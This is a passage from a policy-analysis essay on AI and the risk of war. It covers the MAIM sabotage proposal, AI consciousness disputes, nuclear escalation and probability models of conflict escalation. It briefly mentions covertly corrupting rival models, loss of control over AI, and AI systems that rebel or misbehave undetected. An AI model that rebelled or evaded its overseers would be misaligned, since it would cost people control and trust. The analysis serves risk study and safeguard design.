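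Ferguson argues that Xi might not wait, both because of "the paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader" and because of a rational fear that delay increases the risk of an American cyberattack. Both reasons are speculation about what Xi thinks. Any government that lagged behind a hostile power would have the same rational fear, so ideology adds to the argument only if the paranoia is real.

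The nuclear comparison also partly contradicts the prediction. Stalin's Soviet Union, a Marxist-Leninist state, spent the years of the American monopoly building its own bomb and did not go to war to end the monopoly sooner. It did blockade West Berlin in 1948, a step short of war that resembles Ferguson's customs scheme. The precedent suggests that a weaker ideological power might take a serious risk without deliberately starting a war.

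Fearon doubts that AI could give one nuclear power that much control over another. In his essay for the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, he argues that AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state or a perfect defence against its missiles. He argues that even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade such a rival. He worries more that AI could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or subvert a society from within.

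His argument should reassure a government that fears invasion, but it is less reassuring to one that fears subversion, as revolutionary governments and their neighbours often have done. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack because it feared a disarming first strike that was technically impossible.

### The proposal to deter a race by sabotage

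In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a way to make these fears stabilising. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. If every state expected this, none would openly seek dominance.

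*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supplies. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

Both conditions may be hard to maintain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage could stop working as states protect their projects better. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state would also have to recognise when to act. This may be harder than recognising a missile attack, because a rival's training run may look much the same whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or a decisive advantage.

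The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in detail in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes their objection that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and replies that it is self-defence. It also says that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the policy, but it does not show that threatening it would keep the peace.

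Secrecy creates another difficulty because, as Mueller notes, a state that cannot identify a saboteur cannot credibly threaten to punish one. Governments that expected sabotage would also be quick to blame their main rival for any failure at a data centre. An ideological group that wanted a confrontation could therefore attack an AI project and let the rival take the blame, as in Johnson's scenarios of catalytic war. The MAIM proposal concerns states, so extending it to such groups is an inference, but MAIM would make a false accusation more believable.

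The proposal also assumes that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate the world. Wildeford lists this among the proposal's four main claims in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the claim is too strong, and states that acted on it would be risking war to prevent something less than conquest. Ideology would make that mistake more likely, because a government that expected to lose its political system would act on weaker evidence.

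Several critics want to reduce the fear rather than rely on it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry hard to disable, so that a state could survive an attack or a rival's temporary lead without having to strike first. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable. Ferguson prefers an arms control agreement, and thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind. However, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets.

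### Disputes over AI consciousness

People may also come to disagree about whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, describe four futures, according to whether advanced AI is conscious and whether most people believe it is. They rate the risk of geopolitical instability in each:

| Is AI conscious? | Do most people believe it is? | Risk | Main expected cause |
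|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Moderate | Ideological disagreement |
| Yes | Yes | Moderate | Competition for resources, human disempowerment |
| No | Yes | Moderate | Competition for resources, human disempowerment |
| No | No | Low | Nothing specific to AI consciousness |

In the first of these futures, most people use AI as a tool while a minority recognises that it is conscious. Fernandez and colleagues expect that even a very small minority could cause serious trouble, because its members could use powerful AI and would believe the stakes were enormous. They might also side with AI systems that rebelled.

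The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, gave no probabilities, and call them a rough guide. The paper uses "instability" to cover economic crisis and civil unrest as well as armed conflict, and it does not explain how ideological disagreement would lead to a war between states. One possibility is that some countries would give AI systems legal rights while others continued to treat them as property. Governments or activists in the first group might then try to free AI systems in the second, much as Catholic and Protestant rulers once intervened on behalf of fellow believers abroad.

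The difference between the moderate and low ratings also depends on whether the AI is actually conscious, which people in the dispute could not check. There is no accepted test for AI consciousness, so a society that wrongly dismissed conscious AI would look much like one that was right to dismiss it, and a movement for AI rights could be equally angry in both. Fernandez and colleagues consider the second case safer mainly because they think developers are very unlikely to create conscious AI by accident, so a society could stay there by choosing not to build it. That is a confident assumption for a paper that also describes future AI consciousness as a matter of "radical uncertainty".

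## Expert assessments and step-by-step risk models

A risk pathway model sets out the events that lead from a hazard to the harm, sometimes with a probability for each. Unlike a rating such as "moderate", it shows how a dispute would turn into a war. This makes it easier to see what a safeguard would prevent and which assumption a sceptic should question.

### Military AI and nuclear escalation

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to do this by themselves in the near future, partly because there would be far too few of them. They cite a 2019 estimate that armed forces worldwide would buy about 80,000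 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Supply has probably become less of a limit since the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues report, for example, that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones at a single Russian site.

Maas and colleagues worry more about AI in combination with nuclear weapons. They describe six ways it could help to cause a nuclear war:

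- A government lets AI authorise a launch or choose the targets.
- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe it will, and they decide in haste.
- AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a power grid.
- Disinformation leaves leaders with a false picture of events.
- Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI makes an enemy's nuclear forces easier to find, so striking first looks more attractive.

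AI Frontiers predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. This conflicts less than it seems to with the assessment by Maas and colleagues, who also found few states seriously interested in automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In most of their scenarios, people still make that decision, but they might make it in a hurry or on false information.

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch when it deployed Perimeter, a system that kept a small number of human operators. Once switched on in a crisis, Perimeter could launch the nuclear arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Fear of losing the leadership in a first strike explains such a system at least as well as Communist doctrine does.

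Ideology could affect several of the factors that Maas and colleagues think determine the danger, though it is not itself on their list. A government that expects subversion may feel more vulnerable, keep its forces more ready to fire and refuse to talk to its rival. Ideology has much less to do with other factors, such as how well old command systems work with new software. An ideological movement without a state could exploit false information or weak computer security. Maas and colleagues warn that third parties might use a confused information environment to set two states against each other.

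Their chapter reviews other people's research and describes hypothetical scenarios, without giving probabilities. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes most of the new literature on AI and war for concentrating on risks and ethics and neglecting bargaining advantages. It argues that a state that can process more information is more likely to spot both opportunities and dangers. A government might use this ability to find an acceptable settlement or a good moment to attack.

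### Chin's seven dimensions and three stages

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) combines two methods. One describes each risk along seven dimensions, which helps risk managers find measures that suit all risks of the same type. The other traces a scenario from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to a consequence. Chin applies both to six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and geopolitical risk.

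In the cyber scenario, the hazard is a model capable of cyberattacks, the event is an attack, and the possible consequences include damage to critical infrastructure and more international conflict. In the geopolitical scenario, the hazard is an already unstable relationship between states, almost anything could be the event, and the consequence is war. Countries racing to develop AI create this instability without intending to, so Chin codes geopolitical risk as unintentional and second-order, meaning a side effect of something else.

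A group that used AI to start a war on purpose would fit neither scenario. Chin's definitions suggest how to code it, as the last column shows:

| Dimension | Question | Cyberattack (Chin) | Geopolitical risk (Chin) | Provocation by an ideological group (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by working or by failing? | Working | Variable | Working |
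| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause the harm? | Variable | Variable | People using AI |
| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting? | One | Variable | Several |
| Linearity | Is the path to harm direct, or does it involve feedback? | Direct | Feedback | Feedback |
| Reach | Does the harm spread to third parties? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a side effect of another? | Direct | Side effect | Later effect |

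The inferred coding differs from Chin's coding of a cyberattack because a provocation needs other people to react. The provoking attack may itself do little damage. The war comes from two governments responding to each other, and one of them may have had no part in the attack.

Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each pathway covers only one scenario. Chin also expects risks to combine. In one example, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. This involves deliberate action by a government, but Chin does not work it out step by step.

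### From an ideological aim to a war

Joining the cyber and geopolitical scenarios gives a pathway for a movement that wants two states to fight. Each step offers a chance to stop it:

1. The movement obtains an AI system that will help it. Developers can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and protect their models from theft. None of this works if the movement runs a freely available model on its own computers.
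2. It carries out a cyberattack or spreads a fabrication that points to a rival government. Stronger computer security can defeat the attack, and police may find the people behind it.
3. The targeted government takes the incident seriously. Reliable records of where an image or video came from can help officials to dismiss a fake.
4. That government blames its rival. Investigators may identify the real culprit, and the rival can offer evidence of its innocence through a private channel.
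5. It retaliates. Leaders can wait for better evidence or choose a response that kills nobody.
6. The rival hits back and the fighting spreads. Outside governments can mediate, and firm human control of nuclear weapons can keep a limited clash from becoming a nuclear war through a machine's error.

The movement needs every step to succeed, so one good safeguard could be enough to stop it. But the steps are not independent, because a government that already expects an attack will be quicker to believe the fabrication, blame its rival and retaliate. The same incident could therefore be harmless in an ordinary month and very dangerous during a crisis.

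Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent for a serious cyberattack. The malware reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. It did far more physical damage than a fabricated video could, yet no war followed. Even after a successful attack, the later steps toward war often don't happen.

The pathway is shorter if the ideological actor is a government. A government can attack openly, so there may be no false accusation to correct, and its leaders may not want a mediator. Fact-checking and attribution then matter much less than deterrence and the other side's restraint.

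### An equation for small conflicts that become great-power wars

Kempkey and colleagues turn pathways of this kind into equations. They study non-great-power conflict, which includes civil wars, proxy wars, conflicts with armed groups and any other war that is not between great powers. Their first model follows a particular conflict as it escalates:

P(great-power war | smaller conflict) = R_conflict × R_involvement × R_escalation × (1 − R_de-escalation)

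R_conflict is the frequency of smaller conflicts that great powers could plausibly join. R_involvement is the chance that great powers back opposite sides. R_escalation is the chance that this leads to a direct confrontation between them, and R_de-escalation is the chance that they contain it.

Suppose there are 2 such conflicts a year, great powers take opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and governments contain 95% of the escalations. These numbers are invented. The result is

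2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.002,

or one great-power war every 500 years on average. If governments contained 90% of escalations instead, the result would double to 0.004, or one war every 250 years. A drop of five percentage points in the success of diplomacy would be as dangerous as a doubling in the number of conflicts.

The left side of the equation is mislabelled. It denotes the probability of a great-power war given that a smaller conflict has occurred, but the first factor on the right is a number of conflicts per year, so the right side gives a yearly frequency. Without that factor, the right side gives the probability for a single conflict, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001.

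The available evidence does not settle which numbers to use. For great-power involvement, Kempkey and colleagues cite research on how often states honour their alliances. The rate is 23% to 30% across all treaty obligations but about 75% for specific military commitments, so the choice between them could triple the estimate. Neither rate is quite the right measure, because a great power can join a conflict without a treaty and can honour a treaty without facing another great power.

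They list Huth's failure rate of 41.4% beside the escalation factor. Using that rate in the example would raise the result from 0.002 to about 0.008. This probably exaggerates the danger, because Huth did not count clashes between great powers.

We cannot settle the matter from the Cold War record either, because 40 years without a great-power war would be likely at a rate of 0.002 a year (92%) and at twice that rate (85%). Near misses could be more informative, because they show how often confrontations arise and how often governments contain them. In September 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reported a near miss between the two nuclear powers. If that account is right, the incident would count in the model as a contained escalation.

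### An equation for a more dangerous world

Small conflicts can also make great-power war likelier without spreading. They may damage trust, strain alliances or speed up an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues represent this with a second equation:

P(great-power war | smaller conflicts) = E_instability × R_crisis × R_crisis-to-war

R_crisis is how often great powers have a crisis with each other, and R_crisis-to-war is the share of those crises that end in war. E_instability is a multiplier for the effect of smaller conflicts, where 1 means no effect and a higher value means these conflicts make the world more dangerous.

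If great powers had a crisis every five years and 1% of crises led to war, there would be 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 wars a year without any effect from smaller conflicts. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise the rate to 0.003. Smaller conflicts would add only 0.001 of that, although the equation gives the full 0.003.

The baseline is hard to measure because it should exclude the effects of smaller conflicts, and no period without those effects is available to study. Kempkey and colleagues point to a database of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. But the database is not limited to crises between great powers, and it covers a period with many smaller wars. Using this figure as the baseline would therefore count some of the effect of smaller conflicts twice.

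### What Kempkey and colleagues conclude about war

They judge whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor in the two equations, but do not assign numbers. They also examine three pathways.

The most direct pathway is escalation through a proxy conflict or an alliance. In the South China Sea, a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could draw in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. In Sudan, at least six outside states have supplied one side or another, and a Russian naval base lease could bring Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea. AI might add to the danger if an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target or if fabricated media interfered with diplomacy. Kempkey and colleagues think this pathway is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, though perhaps only slightly.

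They are more confident that smaller conflicts will worsen relations between great powers in general. Weak states may change patrons, as three military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russia. A new patron's commitments are untested, so rivals may be tempted to probe them. In 2024, 61 active conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think the destabilising effect will become "likely" as fabricated media improve, unless verification tools keep up.

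The third pathway is an arms race that starts in smaller wars. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller conflicts speed up the spread of military AI. It is much less clear whether this makes war between great powers more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour the defender can make war less attractive. A 2026 RAND assessment led by Zachary Burdette suggests that AI may favour countries that can produce cheap weapons in large numbers, which could encourage rivals to try to outproduce each other.

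Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether smaller wars could lead people to lose control of AI. An army under pressure might deploy an unreliable system too early, give it too much authority and fail to notice when it misbehaves. They judge this pathway too speculative to express as an equation. Fear of defeat could also make commanders more cautious about unpredictable AI systems.

### The terrorism equation

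For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that more small wars are "likely or probable" to increase expected harm as AI improves. Their ratings differ by pathway:

| Pathway | More attempts | More successes | More severe attacks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
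| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

These terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely or probable" means 55% to 75% and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%. Kempkey and colleagues use "somewhat likely" for much of their analysis of war, but that term is not on the scale, so those judgements are harder to interpret.

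Ideology bears on this formula more directly than on the equations for war, because it can supply the motive for an attempt. It also helps move fighters between countries. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home and joined a plot, but plots that included such people were more likely to kill. A group that depends on local people for recruits and money has reason to avoid killing them indiscriminately, so ideology does not always favour the most destructive attack.

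AI-assisted coordination might matter most to an ideological government that wants armed allies abroad. Iran spent about four decades building its network of such allies by providing training, weapons and money. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten this process by automating communication and planning, but they have found no partnership that would have failed without AI. A chatbot also seems a poor substitute for personal trust built over years.

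The formula measures harm, which is a poor guide to the risk of war between states. The shots at Sarajevo in 1914 killed two people but set off the crisis that led to the First World War. A failed attack adds nothing to expected harm under the formula, but it can cause a diplomatic crisis if the evidence points to a foreign government. To estimate the risk of war, researchers would have to replace severity with the chance that the targeted state blames another state and the chance that it then uses force.

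### Five variables that affect several steps

Kempkey and colleagues identify five conditions that recur in their pathways. They recommend studying these first, because improving one of them could reduce several risks at once.

The quality of information affects whether governments trust each other before a crisis and whether they can negotiate during one. The time available for decisions matters because AI can act faster than diplomats can talk. How great powers perceive threats affects whether they join a smaller conflict and how they treat each other afterwards. The spread of AI capabilities strengthens both armed groups and rival states. The erosion of norms, such as those against using force or arming terrorists, makes dangerous conduct more acceptable.

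Ideology could work through most of the five, though it is not one of them. Propaganda can lower the quality of information, and a government may see a foreign movement as more threatening if the same beliefs are spreading at home. Shared beliefs can also help a movement pass on its skills. Ideology has less effect on the speed of machines, though leaders who believe the decisive moment has come could feel they have less time.

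A change in a shared condition can affect the risk of war more than it affects any single step, because the steps are multiplied together. Suppose worse information raised the escalation rate in the worked example from 10% to 15%, and the share of escalations that governments fail to contain from 5% to 7.5%. Each factor would rise by half, but the frequency of war would more than double, from 0.002 to 0.0045.

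### How the models can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to conflicts that have passed all the earlier steps. Using an average across ordinary conflicts may greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose a fifth of the conflicts that draw in great powers are between bitter rivals. These escalate 30% of the time, and governments fail to contain 17% of the escalations. The other conflicts escalate 5% of the time, and governments fail to contain 2% of those escalations. The averages across all these conflicts are still 10% and 5%, as in the worked example, but the true frequency of war is 0.0044 a year, more than twice the original answer, because the conflicts most likely to escalate are also the hardest to contain.

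Ideology would create this kind of dependence if it made leaders both more aggressive and less willing to compromise. Kempkey and colleagues recommend assessing particular pairs or groups of countries rather than calculating one global average. This approach would avoid some of the error.

Factors can also move in opposite directions. If AI lets great powers back armed groups more cheaply and secretly, they may do so more often, but the secrecy may also make it easier for a rival to ignore the interference. If the chance of involvement rises from 20% to 30% while the chance of escalation falls from 10% to 6%, the result drops from 0.002 to 0.0018, even though great powers interfere in more wars.

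The same trend can appear in several places, which creates a risk of double counting. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI capabilities contributes to both their arms-race and terrorism pathways. Their two equations for war can also overlap. If a proxy conflict causes a crisis that leads to war, the first equation includes it as an escalation and the second may include it as a crisis, so adding the results would count one war twice. Pathways can also reinforce each other, and leaving that out makes the total too low. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate which error is larger.

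The most important limitation is that their verdicts give only the direction of change, not its size. Calling an increase in escalation "likely" would be correct whether the rate rose from 10% to 10.1%, which would change the result of the worked example from 0.002 to 0.00202, or to 50%, which would change it to 0.01. A government therefore cannot use the verdicts to decide how much to spend on preventing the danger. The verdicts also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

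### Forecasts and the Doomsday Clock

Neither Chin nor Kempkey and colleagues forecast a war. Maas and colleagues explain how other researchers have estimated the risk of nuclear war. Those researchers start with the frequency of past accidents and close calls, then ask experts about the later steps, for which there is no record. Such estimates are very uncertain, and adding AI to them means relying even more on judgement.

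AI Frontiers reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, with AI in nuclear decision-making among the concerns. The clock is a symbol, and nobody can check its setting against how often wars occur, so it does not supply the missing probability. It stood at 12 minutes after the Cuban missile crisis, and a literal reading would put the world more than eight times closer to catastrophe now.

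A useful forecast would specify a date, the countries involved and what would count as AI causing the war. The last is difficult to define. If a fabricated video appeared an hour before an attack that generals had planned for months, forecasters could disagree about whether the video caused the war even after reading every document. They could avoid much of this disagreement by forecasting the steps separately, such as whether a government will publicly blame a rival for a fabrication that later proves to be someone else's work.

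### Safeguards

In a model that multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the risk, so the equation alone gives no reason to prioritise diplomacy over, say, keeping great powers out of small wars. But some factors have to change much less than others to have that effect. In the worked example, halving the risk means either cutting great-power involvement from 20% to 10% of conflicts or raising the success rate of de-escalation from 95% to 97.5%. If the real numbers are similar, keeping crisis diplomacy working should be a priority, because even a small drop in its success rate would greatly increase the risk.

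Hotlines and other private channels support de-escalation most directly, because they let a government ask about an incident before it retaliates and explain military movements that look like preparations for war. A denial alone proves little after a false-flag attack, so a call is more useful if the two sides have already agreed on what evidence to share and who will examine it.

Attribution helps at an earlier step by preventing retaliation against the wrong country. Kempkey and colleagues point to Content Credentials, a standard that records the origin and edit history of media. It could help officials confirm that a video is authentic, but it is less useful for exposing a fake, since a record may be missing only because someone used an old camera. Investigators also need time, so attribution works best when states habitually wait before retaliating.

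Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have declared that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This addresses only one of the six scenarios that Maas and colleagues describe, in which a machine orders a launch. A person can still launch because of false intelligence or fear of a first strike. The pledge would protect against more of these dangers if governments also gave leaders longer to decide and kept unreliable AI out of warning systems and the networks that support them. Maas and colleagues recommend working with the defence industry on clear limits and better rules for buying AI. They also caution that extra automatic safety systems can create new risks by making the overall system harder to understand.

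Confidence-building measures could reduce the suspicion that makes incidents dangerous. Maas and colleagues noted in 2023 that most states developing military AI had not pursued such measures with their adversaries. Cory Alpert argues in *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 was an opportunity for the two countries to agree on meaningful guard rails. Alpert worries about both bad actors and AI systems that act on their own. In either case, the two governments might need to convince each other that neither had ordered an attack.

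Company safeguards against misuse can stop a provocation even earlier, before any government has to respond. They offer less protection against a movement with its own model, and almost none against a state that develops AI itself. Kempkey and colleagues favour arms control, better management of alliances and rules for technology to address rivalry between great powers. These measures need governments to cooperate, so an ideology that treats compromise with the enemy as betrayal could both increase the need for them and block them.
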